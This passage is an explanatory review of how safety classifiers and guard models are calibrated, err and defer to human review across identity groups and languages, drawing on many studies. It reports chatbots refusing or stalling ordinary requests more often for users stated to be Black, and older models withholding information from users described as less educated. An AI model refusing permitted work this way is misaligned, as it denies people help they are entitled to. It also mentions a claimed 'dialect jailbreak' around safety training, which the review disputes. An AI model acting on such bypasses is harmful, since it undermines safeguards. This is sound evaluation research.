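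Deferral worked well on average. Surana set aside the comments whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least confident. When the ordinarily trained model decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments that mention women or men, the difference from the background had almost disappeared by the time coverage fell to 80%.

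Comments that mention white people benefited much less. Surana reports that at least 14% of decisions about them were wrong at every level of coverage, although the paper's figures for 70% coverage imply about 12%. Many of the wrong decisions had high confidence scores, so the system never sent those comments to a reviewer. With Group DRO, the error rate among the remaining comments rose as the system deferred more.

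Some of these errors may come from the labels. Surana gives five examples of false positives that mention white people. One calls people "Nazi scum", and another says someone "needs to taste trash himself". Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rude comments, so the model's high scores for these two are defensible.

The study covers one small model and small groups. The table's counts add up to 20,644 comments, but the test set has 20,000, which seems to conflict with Surana's rule that each comment belongs to only one group. The model did barely better than guessing on HateXplain, with an AUC of 0.56, though that test counted offensive posts as harmless unless they were hate speech. The results are a good reason to check calibration after any fairness training, but the exact gaps may not apply to other models.

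### Disability, gender and age

Most evidence on disability concerns comments that mention it. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* that Perspective scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62.

The effect was much smaller in real text. The researchers replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the score by only 0.007 on average, while discouraged ones such as "an insane person" raised it by 0.057. Short test sentences can exaggerate the bias, perhaps because they contain little else for the classifier to use. *Automated Ableism* (2023) tested four sentiment tools and two toxicity tools, and found that all six rated sentences more negatively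 because they contained disability terms.

Biased associations could come from the subjects people discuss alongside disability. In the Civil Comments dataset, Hutchinson and colleagues found that 21% of comments that mention mental illness were toxic, and that these comments often also discussed guns, homelessness or drugs. Every other type of disability appeared in fewer than 100 comments, too few to usefully check calibration.

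Classifiers also make the opposite error, missing hate speech against disabled people. Most of the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited did so frequently. The word-swapping test couldn't show whether disability terms raised scores, because the template sentences contained no such terms and the real posts contained very few.

Comments about women received the most accurate moderation in the same audit. In Surana's results, comments that mention women or men had some of the smallest calibration gaps, though these were also the largest groups. Civil Comments has no labels for age, so researchers cannot use its labels to check calibration for comments about older people or teenagers.

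### Users who state their identity

Testing how a classifier treats comments by women, as well as comments about them, requires information about who wrote each comment. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition*, collected labelled tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They estimated each author's age, gender and race from their profile photo, and took their country from the profile. Unlike the 2019 studies of dialect, this method doesn't infer identity from the same words that the classifier scores.

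The estimates from photos are imperfect, however. When crowd workers checked 50 users per language, the estimates matched their judgment for 94% of users on gender, 88% on race and 83% on age. The Polish tweets came from only 86 users, too few to represent Polish speakers.

Chatbot users sometimes say who they are, and a chatbot may also remember it from an earlier conversation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether knowing a user's identity affects how often a model refuses to help. The study gave two models about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others stated no identity, but the instruction was written in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

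One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The table gives the results for the other, Gemma-3-12B. In a hard refusal, the model says it can't or won't answer. In a soft refusal, it avoids the task in some other way, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Hard refusals (of 2,201) |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.6% | 7 |
| States that the user is white | 20.0% | 15 |
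| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.5% | 6 |
| African American English | 5.3% | 3 |
| Singapore English | 0.7% | 2 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.3% | 5 |

Comparing the stated identities with each other is clearest, because the prompts differ by a single word. Changing "white" to "Black" raised soft refusals by 8.6 points. Comparing a stated identity with a dialect is harder, because the profiles also mention gender and a job.

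Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates for dialect as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets around the model's safety training. The refusal rates for African American English don't support this. It drew slightly more soft refusals (5.3%) than standard English with no stated identity (4.3%), which is the fair comparison. The researchers also wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model and put only the instruction in dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

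These figures measure how a chat model responds, not how a safety classifier scores a message. The soft refusals may also have had little to do with safety, since asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is reasonable. But the sentences were the same for every user, so the missing endings can't explain why the model asked a Black user for more information more often than a white one. The extra question is still a burden, though a much smaller one than having a message blocked.

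Every user profile in the experiment described a man with the same job, and none mentioned age or disability, so the experiment can't compare users by gender, age or disability. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara that placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with poor English or little education. Those models are now old. The questions also came from standard tests, so the study doesn't show how a safety classifier would score messages that second-language speakers write themselves.

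## Guard models across languages

Guard scores are often poorly calibrated even on standard benchmarks. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks, using the variant of ECE based on confidence in the verdict. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard was at least 90% confident in most of its verdicts on prompts, more than its accuracy justified.

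These averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.044 on one set of prompts to 0.338 on another. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and PPV, so it is high only when a guard catches most harmful messages and most of its flags are correct.) When WildGuard checked chatbots' answers to such prompts, its ECE was 0.092 for Qwen's answers and 0.373 for Koala's. A single word could also change a score considerably. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" on its own 18%.

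Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.140, and raised MD-Judge's average ECE on responses from 0.114 to 0.145. They fitted the scaling factor on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. None of the methods they tried worked for every guard and every kind of text.

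Changing the chatbot can quadruple a guard's calibration error, so changing the language could plausibly do as much, but few published studies have measured this. Liu and colleagues did not break down their results by language, and the multilingual evaluations from 2026 mainly report F1, error rates or AUC. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.8 for Thai messages therefore has little published evidence about what share of messages with that score are harmful.

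### How developers cover more languages

Most labelled safety data is in English, so developers usually translate it. PolyGuard, released in 2025, covers 17 languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes PolyGuard's training set as 1.9 million examples that its developers collected and translated. Qwen3Guard, also from 2025, reportedly covers 119 languages. Sabadin and colleagues note that both guards' multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation from English. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CultureGuard, whose dataset covers nine languages, as another project of this kind.

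Translated data gives a guard model the same topics in every language, but they are mostly topics that English speakers raised. Zhao and colleagues argue that translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings that determine whether a message is harmful. Translation can also make a label wrong if it turns a harmful sentence into a harmless one, or a harmless sentence into a harmful one.

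Developers also rely on transfer, in which a language model that has read text in many languages can apply some of what it learns from labelled examples in one language to another. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier whose 14 training languages did not include Dutch, Polish or Portuguese. Its AUC in those three languages was 0.59 to 0.63, no worse than in the eight training languages they tested (0.52 to 0.64). Relying on transfer seems to have reduced performance little here, but only because the classifier did poorly in every language on this difficult test.

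*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on Astroware AI's prompt guard, addresses a different risk, that a guard may learn to treat a language itself as a sign of harm if most of its training data in that language consists of attacks. Toxicity classifiers made a similar mistake with the word "gay". To prevent this, the developers generated prompts in 46 languages and balanced the harmful and harmless ones. For each of their detailed categories of harm, they also wrote harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the guard would have to rely on the user's intent.

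Developers report good results for these guards on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, many of them translated. On the users' prompts, F1 was 87% for PolyGuard and 88% for the larger version of HaloGuard 1.0. On the chatbots' responses, it was 74% for PolyGuard, 78% for the best version of Qwen3Guard and 83% for HaloGuard 2.0. However, Zhao and colleagues got 57% when they ran PolyGuard on responses from the same benchmark, so a lead of a few points in one paper's table is weak evidence that one guard is better.

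### Misses and false positives by language

Safeguards have generally been weaker against harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little training text and especially little labelled safety data. However, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of the 61 chatbot configurations they tested were least safe in English.

Some of the clearest figures for guard models come from the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, which checks a chatbot's response as the chatbot writes it. Lenin and colleagues report its false positive and false negative rates on PolyGuardPrompts, where 16.6% of the responses are harmful. The last column is calculated from those error rates and the 16.6% base rate.

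| Language | False positive rate | Miss rate | F1 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87% | 80% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 86% | 78% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83% | 75% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 83% | 75% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 74% | 64% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64% | 55% |

In Hindi, the guard missed nearly five times as many harmful responses as in English and wrongly flagged almost three times as many harmless ones. When it flags a Hindi response, it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Its average F1 of 83% across all 17 languages does not reflect this weaker performance in Hindi.

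The true differences between languages may be larger than this benchmark shows. Lenin and colleagues generated new training examples from the guard's mistakes on the benchmark, and training on them cut its average miss rate from 31.7% to 7.5%. The examples weren't copies of the test conversations, but they targeted the same weaknesses, so the guard would probably do less well on other text. After this training, the guard still did worse in Hindi and Thai, though translation errors in the benchmark could account for some of the gap.

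Guard models do not always miss more harmful requests in low-resource languages. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for articles that would spread false claims, such as one that a vaccine causes infertility. They translated the requests by hand into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries, which gave 669,280 prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the prompts in English and only 9.1% in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but it flagged 42.2% in Nepali and 50.3% in Urdu. It flagged 37.8% in French, which has far more text available than Nepali or Urdu.

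These percentages only roughly measure missed harm, because some of the requests, such as one for an article about falling numbers of full-time jobs under President Biden, fall outside Llama Guard 3's categories. The requests were the same in every language, so the categories can't explain the difference between English and Igbo. The test also had no harmless prompts, so the high figure for Urdu could mean that the guard detects harmful requests in Urdu well, or that it flags a lot of Urdu text, harmful or not.

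In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent situations specific to African countries, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts. They translated the prompts into ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. Native speakers checked the translations and labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models had an average weighted F1 of 53% or less across the ten languages. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes, and because about half the prompts were safe, random guessing would score about 50%.

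Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful content, while the other guards tended to flag harmless content. An operator who replaced Llama Guard with one of the others might therefore give speakers of these languages more protection but also wrongly block more of their messages. Higher scores were possible, since a general-purpose model that its developers had adapted to African languages reached 91% on the same task. Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters that was competitive with much larger models.

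Zhao and colleagues extracted rules from 17 regulations and policy documents on AI and generated test messages directly in 13 language settings instead of translating them. The settings included Arabic, Korean, Turkish and Canadian French. On the simplest requests, with all languages combined, PolyGuard missed 33% of the harmful ones and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The largest Qwen3Guard missed 56% and flagged 6%, while OpenAI's moderation service missed 99% and flagged almost none. On requests made harder to recognise and more specific to the region, PolyGuard missed 79% and Qwen3Guard missed 96%.

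Much of this may have little to do with language, because the rules include duties of AI developers that ordinary guards weren't trained to enforce. When Zhao and colleagues gave one guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, the relevant rule with each message, it missed only 6% of the simplest harmful requests but flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Five language models produced the benchmark's labels, and people agreed with the labels 82% of the time.

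BabelGuard, the study's own guard, had similar results in every language, and English was not consistently the best. Across languages, the larger version's F1 ranged from 95% to 99% on the simplest requests, 88% to 93% on the harder ones, and 62% to 68% on responses. Building the training data in each language may have helped, but the training and test requests followed the same rules and templates. None of the 13 settings involves a language with as little labelled text as Igbo. Similar F1 scores can also hide more false positives in one language and more misses in another.

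### Shifted scores and lost ranking quality

A guard can do worse in a language for two reasons. Its scores may all be too high or too low, even though harmful messages still score above harmless ones, or it may be unable to tell the two apart. Recalibration (adjusting a finished classifier's scores) fixes only the first problem.

Suppose a guard model receives 1,000 messages in each of three languages, with 100 harmful messages per language, and gives each message one of two scores. In English, the scores are calibrated. In language X, the guard sorts the messages exactly as it does in English, but its "unsafe" logit minus its "safe" logit is always 2 lower. In language Y, it uses the same two scores as in English but often gives them to the wrong messages.

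| | English | X: shifted scores | Y: lost ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score (100 messages) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Harmful among them | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Lower score (900 messages) | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Harmful among them | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Miss rate after recalibration | 20% | 20% | 100% |
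| False positive rate after recalibration | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0% |

Adding 2 to the difference in logits gives language X the same scores and error rates as English, even though X looks like the bigger problem before recalibration, when the system flags nothing. To make this correction, an operator needs only enough labelled messages to estimate the size of the shift.

In language Y, recalibration lowers the higher score from 0.80 to 0.20 and raises the lower one from 0.02 to 0.09. Both scores are now accurate, but neither reaches the threshold, so the system no longer flags any messages, harmful or harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch only 20 harmful messages and wrongly flag 80 harmless ones. To improve on this, the operator needs a guard that better separates harmful from harmless messages in language Y.

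AUC distinguishes the two cases directly, and error rates sometimes do too. If a guard makes more of both errors in one language than in another, no change of threshold can bring both down to the other language's level. HaloGuard 2.0 makes more of both errors in Hindi than in English. Matching its English miss rate of 4.6% would push its Hindi false positive rate above 12.8%, compared with 4.7% in English. At least part of the problem in Hindi must therefore be lost ranking quality. Llama Guard 3's low rate in Igbo could have either cause, because nobody knows how often it flags harmless Igbo prompts.

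### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured ranking quality, false positives and false negatives for five systems that anyone can download. One was a word list that flags any message containing a listed word, and another was the toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages. The other three were guard models: PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion.

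The test cases came from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which extends it to ten more languages with cases that native speakers wrote or checked. In each language, the test used about 140 hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The 880 to 970 harmless cases resembled hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The guards scored all the hateful cases but, in most languages, only a sample of the harmless ones.

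Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. The speakers' yes-or-no answers don't rank the cases, so the researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals AUC. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because their AUC doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold.

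In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse than native speakers at separating the cases, by 6 to 55 points. The word list scored between 0.43 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The table gives the results for the two larger guards, which did best overall.

| | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | Native speakers |
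|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 25% | 10% | 0.84 | 59% | 2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 26% | 11% | 0.83 | 59% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 26% | 12% | 0.82 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30% | 12% | 0.80 | 63% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 0.80 | 61% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
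| German | 31% | 16% | 0.78 | 65% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 0.77 | 64% | 3% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Three of the four exceptions are the guards' results in French, and the fourth is PolyGuard's in Dutch. The French results reflect disagreement about the test more than good performance, because the French speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful.

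The larger guards did much better than the small Qwen3Guard in nine languages, but not in Arabic or Hindi. Average AUC across the nine rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger guards. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard's training data included both languages. Native speakers did well in both, so the cases were not too ambiguous to classify. A buyer who compared only average scores would miss that speakers of Arabic and Hindi get almost none of the improvement.

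The two larger guards ranked hateful cases above harmless ones nearly equally well, but they made different errors. At its standard threshold, PolyGuard flagged about 60% of the harmless cases and missed very few hateful ones outside Arabic and Hindi. Qwen3Guard flagged about half as many harmless cases and missed more hate. In most languages, an operator could probably make one guard behave much like the other by moving its threshold. In romanised Hindi, where the AUC was 0.54, every threshold gives poor results.

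The toxicity classifier's scores shifted between languages, with a typical harmless case scoring 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless cases in French and 58% in Portuguese, but missed 54% of the hateful ones in French and 25% in Portuguese. Across the eleven languages, it tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless cases, with a correlation of −0.73. Recalibrating each language separately could even out these errors, but they would stay high in every language because the classifier's AUC never exceeded 0.64.

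Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except romanised Hindi, and their statistical test found that the differences between languages in missed hate were too large to be chance. They also emphasise that PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, but this is not well established, because their test found that false positive rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce.

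The study's cases are also artificial, and each language has only about 20 sentence templates for the hateful ones, so the results are less precise than 140 cases would suggest. Because the hateful cases contain no obvious insults and the harmless ones resemble hate, the guards would probably rank ordinary messages better. Developers built the guards to check requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech between people. HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may be in some systems' training data, which would inflate their scores. None of the eleven languages has as few resources as Igbo or Oromo, for which the results could be worse.

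The three researchers also have a commercial interest, since they founded or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Tuteliq works on the approach their paper favours, which judges messages by what they do instead of by their wording. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the systems' outputs, so others can check the figures. Their interpretation of the figures is less certain, because a guard could have a low AUC in Arabic either because it relies on wording or because it understands Arabic poorly.

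### Romanised Hindi and Arabic dialects

Multilingual HateCheck uses the Latin alphabet for Hindi, as many people do in informal messages online. The word list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script, so it flagged no Hindi cases, which gave it a false positive rate of zero but meant it missed all the hateful ones. Each of the three guards also flagged a smaller share of harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, and missed a larger share of hateful ones. Counting only false positives would make four of the five systems appear to treat Hindi speakers best.

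Software can detect hate in romanised Hindi. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful cases, and its AUC of 0.64 was its highest in any language, though it also flagged 58% of the harmless cases. The test didn't include the same cases in Devanagari, so we can't tell how many of the guards' errors were due to the script. Hindi was also HaloGuard 2.0's worst language on a different benchmark, which suggests that the script may not be the only cause.

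Romanised text can also undermine corrections made separately for each language. If software mistakes a romanised Hindi message for English, the system will apply the correction for English scores. The same could happen when people mix two languages in one sentence, as is common in multilingual societies. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that each example in HaloGuard 2.0's training data uses only one language, so the guard only partly covers mixed-language messages.

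Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal writing and regional varieties in everyday conversation. Users are likely to write to a chatbot in their own variety, but most Arabic safety tests use the standard language or don't record which variety they contain. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties.

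They used the prompts to test Arabic chatbots and found that a chatbot's safety in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. A chatbot's average could also stay steady while its answers on one type of harm got worse. The same might be true of guard models, and an operator would then need labelled messages in each variety to check the scores. But the benchmark contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether a guard blocks too much ordinary conversation in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic.

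Abdelnasser and colleagues used guard models to judge whether the chatbots' answers were harmful. The candidates included PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which both had an AUC of only 0.59 in Arabic in the five-system comparison. Judging a chatbot's answer to a dangerous request may well be easier than recognising hate without insults, but if a guard understands a dialect less well than the standard language, its errors could look like a change in the chatbot's safety. To reduce this risk, the team compared the guards' judgements with human labels and used the guard that best matched those labels.

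## One threshold for everyone: blocking, passing and human review

The simplest way to run a safety classifier in many languages is to apply the same thresholds to every message. Whether this treats people alike depends on how likely a message with a given score is to be harmful in each language, and on how often the classifier is confident enough to decide without human review.

### Setting thresholds from costs

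Under the earlier cost rule, a system blocks a message whose score *s* exceeds *c*<sub>FP</sub>/(*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>miss</sub>), where *c*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive and *c*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of a miss. At that threshold, the expected cost of blocking, (1 − *s*)*c*<sub>FP</sub>, equals the expected cost of letting the message through, *s c*<sub>miss</sub>.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any choice between two actions and points out that the best action can be the one suited to the less likely outcome. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a platform may likewise block a message that is probably harmless if letting a harmful one through would be bad enough.

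Human review adds a third option, which costs about the same whatever the message contains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's rule, from 1970, for the case where each error costs 1 and a review costs *c*. The system passes messages that score below *c*, blocks those above 1 − *c*, and sends the rest to a person. If *c* is more than 0.5, no message is worth reviewing. When the two errors have different costs, messages that score between *c*<sub>review</sub>/*c*<sub>miss</sub> and 1 − *c*<sub>review</sub>/*c*<sub>FP</sub> are worth reviewing.

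In the two-group example, suppose wrongly blocking or wrongly passing a message costs 10 and a review costs 3. The platform then reviews messages that score from 0.3 to 0.7 and blocks those that score higher. These costs agree with the earlier ones of 3 for a needless review and 7 for a miss, because a miss costs 7 more than the review that would have prevented it. The table shows what happens to group B's 1,000 messages if reviewers make no mistakes.

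| Group B | Uncorrected scores (0.8 and 0.2) | Corrected scores (0.62 and 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100, of which 38 harmless | 0 |
| Passed | 900, of which 360 harmful | 0 |
| Sent to review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | 3,980 | 3,000 |

With the uncorrected scores, the system decides every message in B itself and makes 398 mistakes that nobody sees. With the corrected scores, it sends all 1,000 messages to human reviewers. The correction doesn't make the classifier better at separating B's messages, but it shows the operator that these messages need human review. In A, the corrected scores are 0.82 and 0.18, far enough apart for the system to decide every message. Coverage, the share of messages that a system decides without deferral, is therefore 100% in A and zero in B, even though both groups have perfectly calibrated scores.

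The cost rule fails when a score differs from the real chance of harm. B's messages at 0.8 scored above the blocking threshold, although they had a 62% chance of harm and should have gone to human review. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a real case in the COMPAS data from Florida, where women with a risk score of seven reoffended less than half the time and men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A court that detained everyone with that score would hold women who were less risky than some of the men it released. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men.

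Scores are easier to handle when they are wrong in the same way everywhere. If a score of 0.8 meant a 62% chance of harm in every language, the operator could raise one threshold for everyone, but if it means 62% in Bengali and 80% in English, no single threshold applies the same standard to both.

### English and fifty other languages

Language models can also be less confident in some languages even when their answer is right. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this on three commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each service takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option.

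The researchers took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and had the services pick the user's intent from 59 options. The system acted on the top option if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the right intent with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

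| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Average coverage in the other 50 languages | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| English's lead on requests answered correctly in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| The same, after translation into English | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| English's lead in coverage, with a threshold for each language | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
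| The same, after translation into English | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

The fourth row is the study's main result. Yao and colleagues set this measure in a written plan before sending any of these requests. English did better than all 50 languages on all three services. The comparison includes only requests that the model got right in both languages, so lower accuracy outside English can't fully explain the gap. Awkward translation can't fully explain it either. In a separate test, native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, but the services still handled the English versions 25 to 33 points more often.

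The automatic decisions were rarely wrong, with an error rate of at most 8.2% in any language. The main disadvantage for speakers of languages other than English was delay. For 32% of all Swahili requests, OpenAI's model had the right answer but deferred anyway, compared with 22% of English requests.

On OpenAI's model, this gap did not show up in ECE, which was within 1.8 points of English in every language, while coverage differed by up to 32 points. Suppose a model gives every English answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and gives every Swahili answer 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. ECE is zero in both languages, but at a threshold of 0.9 the system handles all the English requests and none of the Swahili ones. On the other two services, ECE was clearly higher than in English for one language and six languages, respectively, but coverage was clearly lower for more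 than 40.

When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, chosen to keep errors among the automatic decisions to about 5%, English's lead in coverage grew. On the Microsoft and Perplexity services, English's error rate had been below 5% at the shared threshold, so they could lower its threshold, which raised its coverage by 6 to 9 points. The other languages gained only one or two points on average. On OpenAI's model, English coverage hardly changed and the other languages lost about eight points. A lower threshold helps only if the additional answers are mostly right, and the models were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones outside English.

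Translating each request into English before classifying it nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold. Translation helped less when every language had to meet the 5% error target, which suggests that it raises the model's confidence more than it improves how well that confidence separates correct classifications from incorrect ones.

The study was about recognising what users want, so its figures don't apply directly to harm. But a guard model with a review range works in much the same way, and it could be just as likely to send Swahili messages to human review. Most guards are trained for one task, and the study's closest equivalent is a small classifier trained on the same task in all 51 languages. Its gap on requests answered correctly in both languages was only 1.8 points. But it decided 91% of the English requests automatically, and up to 13.9% of its automatic decisions in a language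 were wrong. A guard like that would send few messages to reviewers in any language, and the differences between languages would show up mainly as errors.

### Confident mistakes

Deferral to human review works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. On a harder task, judging how two sentences relate logically, OpenAI's model was often wrong at high confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, 11% of its automatic decisions were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu. Checking only coverage, the share of cases decided automatically, would not reveal this problem. Yao and colleagues also tested a small open model that decided 71% to 83% of these cases in every language, with error rates of up to 34%.

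Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a similar problem in toxicity classification. They divided Civil Comments into four groups, by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As their model deferred more comments, its accuracy on the rest rose on average. In the group where it was least accurate, accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell, because the model made many of its mistakes there with high confidence. Deferral also helped less on Surana's comments that mention white people than on the other comments.

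Equalising accuracy across groups before adding deferral may help. When Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which focuses on the group where the model performs worst, deferral improved accuracy in every group. Surana used the same method but found that errors rose with deferral. An operator would therefore have to test the combination before relying on it.

### A threshold for each language

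Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared shared and separate thresholds for a lightweight classifier that sorts news by topic in 16 languages used in Africa. They wanted to guarantee that at most 10% of articles would receive a wrong automatic label. They used labelled articles to set a cut-off that the classifier's probability for the correct topic meets in 90% of cases. For a new article, the system keeps every topic whose probability meets the cut-off. If exactly one topic remains, the system assigns it. Otherwise, a person decides.

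When all languages shared one cut-off, the correct topic's score met it for 90% of articles overall but only 77.5% of Somali articles. The system sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person and labelled the rest automatically, getting a fifth of those labels wrong. A separate cut-off for Somali raised the accuracy of the automatic labels to 94%, but 43% of Somali articles then went to a person. Classifying the sentiment of tweets was harder, and separate cut-offs sent 85% of Amharic tweets to a person, compared with 35% of Igbo tweets. As with group B, meeting the same standard required far more human review for some groups.

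The shared cut-off was most dangerous in languages missing from the training data. With it, the system labelled 9% of Oromo tweets by itself, and only 34% of those labels were right, about the same as guessing at random among three answers. With a cut-off set for Oromo, the system deferred 97% of the tweets.

Vangala and Navya consider 100 to 200 labels per language enough. Yao and colleagues needed more, partly because they set a stricter target, limiting errors to 5% of automatic decisions instead of 10% of all messages. They also wanted 90% confidence that each threshold met this target. With 300 labels per language, they found such a threshold in 63% of cases on Microsoft's service and 11% on OpenAI's.

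An operator can instead set a separate threshold for each language so that every language has the same false positive rate. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, used this method to test watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise AI-written text. For each of 11 languages, they scored text without a watermark and set the threshold so that the detector would flag at most 1% of it. They compared these thresholds with a single threshold set on all the languages together.

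For one combination of watermark and language model, the shared threshold caught no watermarked text in any language. The detector could tell watermarked from unwatermarked text, with an average AUC of 0.986, but the threshold was too high. Separate thresholds for each language caught 80% on average. For another combination, separate thresholds raised detection only from 22.5% to 23.7%, because the detector had little signal, with an average AUC of 0.62. Separate thresholds aren't always the best remedy even when the signal is strong. In the first case, stray text in the wrong language had pushed up the shared threshold, which caught 98.7% once that text was removed.

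The same method would suit safety classifiers in languages with few labels, because it needs only harmless messages, which are usually plentiful. Nemecek and colleagues required at least 200 texts per language to set a threshold at a 1% false positive rate. But the method doesn't limit misses, and it can apply different standards of risk in different languages. In the two-group example, 6.6% of B's harmless messages have a corrected score of 0.62. To keep B's false positive rate at or below A's 2.4%, the system would have to flag nothing in B and let all 422 harmful messages through.

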